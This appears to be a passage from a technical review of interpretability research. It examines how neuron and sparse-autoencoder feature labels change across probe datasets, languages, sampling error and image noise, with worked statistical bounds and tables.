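For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked what particular songs mean. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on a specific date, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each corpus on its own would have suggested a convincing label.

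To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they had anything in common. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the embedding space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were random.

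| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences that fit a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

A neuron's patterns often changed from one corpus to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. The average would be close to 1 if each neuron had one stable meaning that the annotators recognised in every corpus.

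It is unclear how many neurons this average is based on. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but 25 is the sum of their counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6). The percentages therefore appear to describe 25 pairs of a neuron and a corpus, not 25 neurons each examined on all four corpora.

The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. But imagined patterns can't explain the main result, since both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the random sets.

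In BERT, the top examples for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons did, so coherent top examples are not evidence that a neuron has a special role. But in AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found that random rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors. The results are compatible because the BERT annotators could name any pattern they noticed, while Network Dissection counted only units whose activations overlapped substantially with a concept from a fixed list.

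### How one direction selects unrelated examples

Bolukbasi and colleagues say the patterns change mainly because the corpora occupy different regions of the embedding space and similar sentences lie close together within each region. A linear classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from their embeddings.

A small example shows why this is enough. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and each corpus has three clusters of similar sentences. The first neuron's activation is the embedding's first number. The activation in a direction $v$ is the dot product of the embedding with $v$. In this example, $v = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$.

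| Corpus | Cluster | Embedding | Activation of the first neuron | Activation in direction $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (3, 8) | **3** | 4.6 |
| Questions | Mathematics | (1, 9) | 1 | **6.6** |
| Questions | Jobs | (0, 7) | 0 | 5.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (3, 1) | **3** | −1.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Geography | (2, 0) | 2 | −1.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Chemistry | (0, 2) | 0 | **1.6** |

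The first neuron appears to detect songs in the questions and dated events in the encyclopedia, with the same activation for both. The direction $v$ appears to detect mathematics in one corpus and chemistry in the other. Neither represents any of these topics. The most extreme sentences in a corpus usually belong to the same cluster, so almost any direction selects a coherent set of sentences.

Something similar may happen with images. If Pascal's pictures of pets and ADE20K's pictures of whole rooms lie in different regions of a network's activation space, one unit could have horses among its top examples in Pascal and pool tables among those in ADE20K. Network Dissection is less prone to this problem than a list of ten examples because it uses the top 0.5% of all positions, while the top ten sentences in the Quora corpus are 0.006% of the total.

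*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that checking how many top examples fit a description measures only recall, as the paper defines it, and not how often the unit stays inactive when the concept is present. For neuron 221, researchers could have collected all the Quora questions about the meanings of songs and checked how many activated it strongly. A low share would have cast doubt on the label without a second corpus, while a high share would have supported the label for Quora but not for Wikipedia.

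### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an embedding space can represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in this direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie.
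- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences with the concept lie close together, but no direction leads to more of them across the space.

The distinction indicates how far a label applies. If "dog" is a global concept and a unit follows its direction, a label learned from Pascal also holds for Places365. If "dog" is a dataset-level concept, the label describes how activations vary among Pascal images and may be meaningless for Places365. If "dog" is only a local concept, the unit's top examples happen to include some dog pictures, but the label doesn't describe the unit even within Pascal.

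Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts by using words as a stand-in for them. They took 915 words and other tokens that occurred at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next.

| Corpora in which the trend had to be steady | Share of neuron-word pairs |
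|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Chance alone would produce a steady trend in a single corpus in 1.7% of cases. A similar share of pairs has steady trends in all four corpora, but chance would almost never produce four steady trends for the same pair. In more than four fifths of the pairs with four steady trends (about 1.6% of all pairs), the word became more common in all four corpora or less common in all four. If the directions were unrelated, this would be true of only one eighth.

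Global directions therefore exist, but only about 6% of the trends found in a single corpus hold in all four. The true share may be higher, because a little noise can put two of the five groups in the wrong order. The words with steady trends for the most neurons were mostly grammatical, such as "can", "is" and "are". This may be partly because common words have less noisy counts, so BERT could still have global directions for rarer words such as "dog".

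The evidence for local concepts is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how close a direction's top sentences were to each other and how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus, then scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low. They acknowledge that even a high score wouldn't distinguish a local concept from a global one. They rule out a global concept only for directions whose meaning changes between corpora.

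They also checked whether a few unusual sentences were responsible for the changing patterns. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the patterns persisted when they removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

### Whether a mixed corpus solves the problem

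Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Combining the datasets into one seems simpler, and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) relies partly on this, taking its prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. The paper reports on 50 pairs, each made up of a neuron and an attention head (a component that passes information between words). In every pair, the neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and the average was more than four.

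A pattern that appears in several kinds of text is better evidence than one that appears only on Quora, but the top examples from a mixed corpus can still hide a second meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. If two such corpora were merged, all ten top sentences would come from the first, and the pattern in the second would be missed. Listing the top examples separately for each corpus avoids this.

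Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text. Their choice of neurons is a stronger safeguard. They study neurons whose output weights closely match one word, so that an active neuron makes the model more likely to predict that word next. This part of the interpretation comes from the network's weights, so it is the same for every corpus. However, it describes only how the neuron affects the output, not which inputs activate it.

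### Labels for the features of newer language models

The BERT study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about language models. It examined single neurons in one small model, whereas researchers now more often label the features of sparse autoencoders. Another language model usually writes each label after reading the texts that most activate the feature, so the label doesn't have to come from a fixed list that may lack a suitable word. But the texts still come from a particular corpus, which has the same role as a probe dataset.

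Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in Gemma-2-9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". It distinguished English sentences containing "living room" from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, and the feature was most active for English and inactive for French. The label names the right concept but omits that the feature responds to it only in certain languages.

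Other labels in the same study were too narrow or wrong. One feature separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", which Kantamneni and colleagues call incorrect. The label may still have described the texts it came from fairly well, if many of them contained Italian authors' names.

Features selected on one dataset may also fail on others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best were about 80% accurate on the dataset used to select them, but few of the top features did well on other datasets. The autoencoder had features that worked on the other datasets, but the usual selection procedure could miss them.

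*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) is the most controlled test of the labels. It uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss, so the two versions differ only in script. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content rather than language or form. A miss means such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

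| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is about four times the rate for the English paraphrases. Part of this gap comes from the selection, since every feature had already been active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The gap between the last two columns is more reliable because the selection doesn't favour either Serbian script. Karne suggests that the features work less well for Serbian Cyrillic because it is rarer in the training data. This explanation fits the order of the languages but hasn't been tested.

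These results are far less dramatic than those for neuron 221. Even in the worst case, the features were active on 65% of the sentences, so most of them carry over to a language and script that played no part in their selection. The miss rate may also exaggerate the failures, because Karne recorded activations only at the end of each sentence, and a feature that was active only earlier would count as a miss. Still, a feature called "violent content" may miss more of it in Serbian than in English, and someone who uses the feature for monitoring would have no reason to expect this from the label.

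One option is to write new labels for each dataset. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares such labels with fixed ones based on a collection of chatbot conversations. It also compares features from a 70-billion-parameter language model with features from an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's features identified properties of texts more accurately on datasets similar to the autoencoder's training data. They were no better on scientific papers or the Pile, so using a larger model doesn't remove the dependence on the training data.

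In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of corpora, explaining and scoring features of two language models on the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Of the candidate features from the smaller model, Pythia-160M, 258 were active at least once on the Pile, but only 215 on Wikipedia. So at least 43 features that someone could label with the Pile had no examples in the Wikipedia sample.

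For the remaining features, they measured whether those with good explanations on one corpus also had good explanations on the others. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect reliability, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. They computed it for four ways of scoring an explanation, and repeated the test with different random samples from the same corpus.

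| Scoring method | Pythia-160M, different corpora | Pythia-160M, same corpus | Apertus-8B, different corpora | Apertus-8B, same corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.08 |

Reliability across corpora is poor for every method, but it was usually just as poor between samples of the same corpus, so it does not by itself show that features mean different things in different kinds of text. Only fuzzing, which tests whether a description fits individual marked words, was clearly less reliable across corpora than within one corpus for both models. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that, under simulation scoring, the ten best-explained features on the Pile and on general web text overlapped less than random lists would, although the two corpora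 are similar. They attribute this to noise in the choice of examples rather than to features that specialise in one kind of text.

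## How much of the disagreement is sampling error

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that 60 or 69 of 123 units in one network got very different labels from ADE20K and Pascal. Part of this disagreement may be sampling error, because each dataset contains a limited number of images, and even two samples from the same source would sometimes favour different concepts. The rest comes from differences between the sources, which would remain however many images the researchers collected.

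The gap between the sources' base rates for dogs is about 35 times its standard error, so the sources certainly differ. It is much less clear how many labels changed because of that difference.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe unit labelling as roughly the inverse of machine learning. Developers training a network search for one whose output matches a given concept, while researchers labelling a unit search a vocabulary for a concept that matches the unit. Both choose the candidate that scores best on a sample of images, and that score may be higher or lower than the candidate's score on the whole distribution. Yan and colleagues use tools from learning theory to bound this error for labels.

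Let $s(c)$ be the similarity between a unit and a concept $c$ over the whole distribution, and $\hat{s}(c)$ the similarity measured on the probe images. For a vocabulary $C$, their theorem states that with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\max_{c \in C} |\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \leq r$$

The margin $r$ is wide enough that each concept's error exceeds it with probability at most $\delta/|C|$. The probability that at least one of the $|C|$ errors exceeds $r$ is therefore at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary is finite and that the probe images are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

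The chosen concept $\hat{c}$ has the highest measured similarity, but another concept $c^*$ may have the highest true similarity. The measurement can be at most $r$ too high for $\hat{c}$ and at most $r$ too low for $c^*$, so

$$s(\hat{c}) \geq s(c^*) - 2r$$

This guarantees a label almost as good as the best one available, but two samples can easily lead to different labels if several concepts have similar scores.

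For the usual measures of similarity, the margin has the form

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the effective number of images. It depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it measures | Effective number of images $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of images on which unit and concept agree | All $n$ probe images |
| AUC | How well the activation separates images with the concept from the others | $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $\rho$ is the base rate |
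| IoU | Overlap divided by union | Images where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both |
| Recall | Share of the concept's images on which the unit is active | Images with the concept |
| Precision | Share of the unit's active images that contain the concept | Images where the unit is active |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses "recall" for what Yan and colleagues call precision.

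### The margin for Broden's vocabulary

With 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, $\ln(2|C|/\delta)$ is $\ln(47{,}880) \approx 10.8$. For accuracy, 10,000 probe images give a margin of 0.023. For IoU, the margin depends on the number of images in the union. With only 100, it is 0.23, almost six times the detection threshold of 0.04. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 13,500 images in the union, and the possible loss of $2r$ is still as large as the threshold.

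Vocabulary size has little effect on the margin because it enters through a logarithm. Using 20,000 words instead of 1,197 concepts raises the margin for accuracy only from 0.023 to 0.026.

For AUC, base rates can matter more than the size of the dataset. ADE20K has almost twice as many images as Pascal but far fewer dogs, so its margin for "dog" is more than three times as wide:

| Concept | Dataset | Images | Base rate | Margin for AUC |
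|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Pascal | 10,103 | 12.0% | 0.07 |
| dog | ADE20K | 19,733 | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| chair | Pascal | 10,103 | 13.5% | 0.07 |
| chair | ADE20K | 19,733 | 16.7% | 0.04 |

These margins are guarantees rather than estimates of the typical error. They rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which must cover the worst case, a true similarity of 0.5. For a concept with a true IoU of 0.04 and 1,000 images in the union, the guaranteed margin is 0.073, while a normal approximation with the same allowance for 1,197 concepts gives about 0.025. A wide margin can therefore leave a label without a guarantee, but it doesn't mean the label is probably wrong.

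Yan and colleagues also compute IoU differently in their theorem, counting images that either activate the unit or don't, while Network Dissection counts pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, so they are not independent draws. Suppose a union covers 140,000 pixels from 300 images. It is safer to use the number of images in the formula, which gives a margin of 0.13, than the number of pixels, which gives 0.006.

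### Common and rare concepts

Yan and colleagues checked the rates on artificial data for which they knew the true similarities. They simulated a unit active on 5% of images and paired it with either a common concept, present in 5% of images, or a rare one, present in 0.1%. The unit was active on 60% of the common concept's images and 90% of the rare one's. For each case they drew 1,000 datasets of various sizes and recorded the error that 95% of the datasets stayed below.

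Accuracy had the smallest error for both the common and the rare concept. For the common concept, AUC came second, and IoU, recall and precision were about equal. For the rare concept, AUC and recall had much larger errors than IoU and precision. Yan and colleagues suggest using these results to choose a measure, for example by switching away from AUC when concepts are rare.

This advice is questionable, because a small error only helps if it is small compared with the differences between concepts. The following table compares the rare concept's true similarity with that of an equally rare concept unrelated to the unit. The theorem guarantees the right choice between them only if $2r$ is smaller than the difference. The last column gives the number of probe images needed for this, again assuming 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence.

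| Measure | Matching concept | Unrelated concept | Probe images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9508 | 0.9491 | 7.5 million |
| IoU | 0.018 | 0.001 | 1.5 million |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.500 | 119,000 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.05 | 30,000 |

The order is the reverse of that in the simulation. Accuracy converges fastest but hardly distinguishes the two concepts, since both are absent from nearly all images. Recall alone can't replace it, because a unit that detects dogs would also have perfect recall for "poodle".

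In a second simulation, Yan and colleagues labelled a unit from a vocabulary of 1,000 random concepts with base rates between 0.01% and 10%. They compared the true similarity of the chosen concept with that of the best concept in the vocabulary. The difference fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts, so halving it takes four times as many images.

### Resampling the probe dataset

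Researchers can estimate sampling error for a particular unit without relying on worst-case margins. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing one:

1. Draw as many images from the probe dataset as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the unit using this new dataset.
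3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent concept, add concepts to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "horse" wins 60 times, "dog" 25 times, "sheep" 12 times and "cow" three times, the set is "horse", "dog" and "sheep". A set with one concept indicates a stable label, while a set with many indicates that the top label depends a good deal on chance.

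Yan and colleagues applied this to Network Dissection and to the method from *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which needs no concept labels because it uses CLIP to match images with words. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts. The three networks were a ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Base).

| Network | Network Dissection: share of runs with the top label | Network Dissection: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the top label | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs |
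|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the concept's location in the image. This can't be true in general, since Network Dissection was by far the less stable method on ConvNeXt-Base.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often labels would change through sampling error alone. If a unit gets its top label in a share $q$ of the runs, two runs agree with a probability between $q^2$ and $q$. For Network Dissection on the ResNet50, two resampled datasets would therefore give different labels for 21% to 37% of units. The range is 9% to 17% for the vision transformer and 72% to 92% for ConvNeXt-Base.

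So sampling error could account for a substantial part of the 49% or 56% of labels that changed between ADE20K and Pascal. Both datasets are much smaller than Broden as a whole, which should make their labels less stable. But Ramaswamy and colleagues counted only very different labels, while the bootstrap also counts small changes, such as from "sea" to "water". They also included only units that scored above 0.04 on both datasets, and their labels may be more stable than average.

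A direct test would be to bootstrap ADE20K and Pascal separately for each of the 123 units. If the two sets of concepts overlapped after merging synonyms, sampling error would be enough to explain the change. If they had nothing in common, a difference between the datasets would be the more likely cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report such a test.

Yan and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the set includes the best concept, but it is hard to rely on. The best concept must be in the vocabulary and score higher than all others by a margin $\Delta$, and the guarantee is useful only if $r$ can be kept below $\Delta/2$. On ADE20K, unit 383's label "bed" scored 0.069, only slightly higher than "curtain" at 0.064. If the true margin were 0.005, the union would need about 860,000 images.

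The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent experiments, although they all draw on the same images. If the original dataset by chance has unusually few good examples of the best concept, most of the resampled datasets will also have too few. The formula appears in two versions, with $p$ and $1-p$ exchanged, where $p$ is the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept. The sets are therefore better used as a practical check than as a guarantee.

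### Probe images from a different distribution

Neither the theorem nor the bootstrap accounts for a mismatch between the probe dataset and the target data. The theorem bounds the error for the distribution that the probe images come from. Using Pascal images to find out what a unit detects in Places365 violates the theorem's central assumption.

Yan and colleagues don't analyse this case, and the following bound isn't in their paper, but it takes only a small extension of their argument. Let $s_P(c)$ be the true similarity on the probe distribution and $s_T(c)$ the true similarity on the target distribution, and suppose that they differ by at most $d$ for every concept. Let $c_T$ be the best concept for the target data. Whenever the theorem's bound holds,

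$$
\begin{aligned}
s_T(\hat{c}) &\geq s_P(\hat{c}) - d \\
&\geq \hat{s}(\hat{c}) - r - d \\
&\geq \hat{s}(c_T) - r - d \\
&\geq s_P(c_T) - 2r - d \\
&\geq s_T(c_T) - 2r - 2d
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line follows because $\hat{c}$ has the highest measured similarity. Each of the other lines replaces one kind of similarity with another and subtracts the largest possible difference between them. The label chosen on the probe dataset can therefore have a similarity on the target data up to $2r + 2d$ lower than that of the best label.

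More probe images reduce only $r$. If $d$ is 0.05, the bound for IoU never falls below 0.10:

| Images in the union | $2r$ | $2r + 2d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

The loss can be nearly $2d$. Suppose a unit has a similarity of 0.15 with "zebra" and 0.14 with "crosswalk" on the probe distribution. The target data contain no zebras, so the unit's similarity with "zebra" is zero there, and its similarity with "crosswalk" is 0.29. Even with unlimited probe images, the procedure would choose "zebra", and the loss would be 0.29, compared with a $2d$ of 0.30.

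Measuring $d$ requires concept labels for target images, which usually don't have them. For Network Dissection, $d$ also has to include any change in the activation threshold. The scores from ADE20K and Pascal at least suggest that $d$ can be large between two probe datasets. For example, unit 384's IoU for "bicycle" differs by 0.18, although some of that gap may be sampling error.

The bootstrap can't reveal such a mismatch either, because every resampled dataset comes from the same source. If Pascal has no label for cradles, none of the 100 resampled datasets has one, and a cradle detector might get the same wrong label every time.

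*CLIP-Dissect* includes a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of the probe images' distribution. It labels the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose correct labels are the class names. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the labels' similarity to the correct names fell from 0.790 to 0.730 on one scale and from 0.526 to 0.366 on another when the probe images were CIFAR100's training images instead of ImageNet's validation images. Both sets contain 50,000 images, so the number of images can't explain the drop. But CIFAR100's images are tiny, so the drop may be due to their low resolution as much as to what they show.

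Adding Broden's images to the ImageNet validation set more than doubled the number of probe images, but the similarities stayed at 0.790 and 0.523. One would expect this if the validation set was already large enough to make sampling error small.

Research on concept vectors separates the two problems in the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau study sampling error and discuss the low similarity between vectors from different probe datasets as a separate issue. *α-TCAV* (2026) repeats their warning that stable vectors don't guarantee stable TCAV scores.

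### Noise in the same images

Labels can change even if the probe dataset keeps all its images and concepts. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probe images and relabelled the units. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05, for pixel values from 0 to 1, and even the strongest noise was barely visible.

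They compared Network Dissection, using Broden, with MILAN, using the Places365 validation images. In MILAN, another network writes a short description of the image regions that activate a unit most. The results below are for the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places365, with noise in every probe image.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Labels changed, Network Dissection | Descriptions changed, MILAN |
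|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues report in their abstract that noise of 0.02 changed the concepts of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. That figure is for MILAN. For Network Dissection, the figure was about 6% in the deeper layers and close to zero in earlier ones.

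The two columns are not fully comparable. Any new word counts as a change for Network Dissection, whereas for MILAN, Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic similarity score with a cut-off based on their own judgement of 500 pairs of descriptions. By this standard, "plants" and "green grass" are different descriptions, while "doors" and "wall" are not. MILAN may also be more sensitive because it relies on a few top images, and slight noise can change which images those are.

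Noise alters how the images look but leaves the base rates and the number of images unchanged, so these label changes correspond to a small $d$ that comes entirely from appearance, not to sampling error or different content. Real datasets also differ in cameras, compression and resolution, which might have similar effects, particularly on units whose top two concepts are almost tied. Srivastava and colleagues also found that deliberately altering a small share of the probe images can change most labels in the deeper layers, so an auditor should be careful about using a probe dataset supplied by the network's developer.

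## Testing whether the network uses a borrowed concept

A label can stay the same under resampling and noise even if the network doesn't use the concept to make predictions. Several tests examine the concept's role more directly. The weakest only check whether a classifier can detect the concept, while stronger ones switch off units or change the concept in a picture and measure the effect on the prediction.

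### Whether a classifier can learn the concept

If a network uses beds to recognise bedrooms, it must be able to detect beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well classifiers detect concepts with how well a trained network detects classes. For each concept with more than 10 positive examples, they fitted a logistic regression to the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Using features from a Places365 network instead made no significant difference.

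Their measure is average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision over all thresholds. Because precision depends on the base rate, they normalised it by treating every concept as if it were as rare as a class. If a classifier flags a share $t$ of the images with the concept and a share $f$ of the others, its precision at a base rate $b$ is

$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

They set $b$ to 1/365 for the comparison with Places365 and to 1/200 for CUB, which has 200 bird species.

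| Comparison | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places365 classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts and CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared ten randomly chosen scene classes with the five concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition weights most heavily for each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 scored lower than their class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower", 12.6% for "countertop", 11.1% for "bathtub" and 9.6% for "screen door". They argue that a network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets is unlikely to recognise the toilet first and infer the bathroom from it. They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

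One objection is that the comparison is unequal. The Places365 network learned each class from at least 3,068 photographs, while a concept with 11 positive examples has about seven in the training split, so a low score may reflect a shortage of labels. Small objects are also at a disadvantage because the features are averaged over the whole image, and a sconce contributes little to that average.

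A concept with a score of 10% may also be fairly easy to detect, because the low base rate reduces the scores. A classifier that flags half of the images with chairs and 1% of the others has a precision of 91% at ADE20K's base rate for chairs, but only 12% at a base rate of 1/365. At that lower base rate, an AUC of 92%, the average for the 32 concept vectors from ADE20K, corresponds to a normalised average precision of about 12% if the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for images with and without the concept. This doesn't affect the comparison with the classes, which have the same low base rate.

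More importantly, a network can use concepts that it detects unreliably. Suppose it misses 40% of toilets, 40% of showers and 40% of bathtubs, independently of each other. In bathrooms that contain all three, it detects at least one 94% of the time. The bathroom can then be easier to recognise than any of the objects, especially if those objects also appear alone in other scenes, where the network has no other evidence for them.

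The recommended rule would also produce odd results. For "art gallery", it would exclude "painting", "drawing", "frame" and "sculpture" and keep only "binder". For "indoor store", it would exclude "shelf" and keep only "shanties". It would leave "bathroom" and "kitchen" with no concepts.

Failing this test is a reason to distrust a concept's vector, because the vector comes from the same kind of classifier, but the failure isn't evidence that the network ignores the concept. Passing shows that the features contain enough information to detect the concept. They also contain enough to detect many things that don't affect the prediction.

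### Whether the probe images reveal what the final layer does

Retraining the network's final layer tests a whole probe dataset rather than a single concept. The retrained layer's agreement with the original was 63.7% for Pascal, 75.7% for ADE20K and 89.3% for the bird classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues call these figures upper bounds on an explanation's agreement, because the new layer can use all the activations while an explanation can use only the labelled concepts.

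The bound isn't strict, because a formula with a few dozen concepts has far fewer weights to learn than the new layer and could in principle match more predictions. For the Places365 network, the new layer has 365 × 512 = 186,880 weights, and using 60% of the images for training gives an average of only 17 Pascal images or 32 ADE20K images per class. The bird classifier has fewer classes, which makes its result hard to compare with the other two.

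A simple control would separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their content. Researchers could draw 10,103 and 19,733 photographs at random from Places365, matching the sizes of the Pascal and ADE20K sets, and retrain the final layer on each sample. This requires no concept labels, because the final layer learns to copy the network's predictions. If 10,103 Places365 photographs also gave about 64%, Pascal's content wouldn't be the problem. If they gave 85%, its content would account for the difference of about 21 percentage points.

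It would also be useful to test the layer learned from Pascal on Places365 photographs, since the predictions people want to understand are the ones made on those photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues report neither experiment. High agreement on Places365 would show that the probe images are varied enough to reveal how the final layer uses its inputs. It wouldn't validate any concept, because the test doesn't use the concept labels. Low agreement could mean that the probe images are unsuitable or just that there are too few of them.

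### Whether a unit responds to generated pictures of the concept

The probe dataset that produced a label can't provide an independent test of it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, instead generate new images from the label:

1. Enter the label, such as "pool table", into a text-to-image model and generate a set of images, for example 50.
2. Run the network on these images and on control photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset it was trained on. Average the unit's activation over each image.
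3. Compute the AUC of the unit's activation for distinguishing the generated images from the control photographs.

They also report the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs. This indicates how strongly the unit responds, whereas the AUC depends only on the order of the activations.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks, where the correct label for each unit is its class name. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. Generated images activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two distributions overlapped a great deal.

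A further test compared three methods of labelling units near the end of two Places365 networks. Labels from Inverse Recognition had an average AUC of 0.85 in one network and 0.94 in the other. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.82 and 0.92, and MILAN only 0.56 and 0.65. Inverse Recognition has an advantage because it also chooses its labels by AUC. All three methods used 50,000 of the networks' own training images, so the results don't show how well labels from a borrowed dataset would do.

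The method would suit such labels. Unit 239 of the Places365 ResNet18 is labelled a "pool table" detector using concepts from ADE20K and a "horse" detector using concepts from Pascal. Researchers could generate pictures of pool tables and horses, then compare the unit's activations on each set with its activations on the same Places365 photographs. If only the horses activated the unit strongly, "pool table" would probably be wrong. If both did, the unit might detect both concepts, or something the two sets of pictures share.

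Generated images introduce a distribution shift of their own. A picture of a horse is likely to include grass and perhaps a fence, so a unit that responds to pastures could pass the test for "horse". Generated images may also share a look that real photographs lack. The low scores for random names suggest that this look has little effect on output units, but hidden units might be more sensitive to it. Using generated pictures of other concepts as the control images would largely remove its effect.

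Kopf and colleagues note that the text-to-image model may also be unable to draw a concept that is missing from its training data or is abstract, such as "white objects". They think this contributed to the low scores of MILAN, whose descriptions include "similar patterns" and "nothing".

The AUC also depends on how common the concept is in the control photographs. If half of them contain sky, even a perfect sky detector has an AUC of only about 0.75, because it does not score the generated skies higher than the real ones. A detector of something absent from the control photographs can reach 1. The test therefore tends to give higher scores to concepts that do not occur in the target data.

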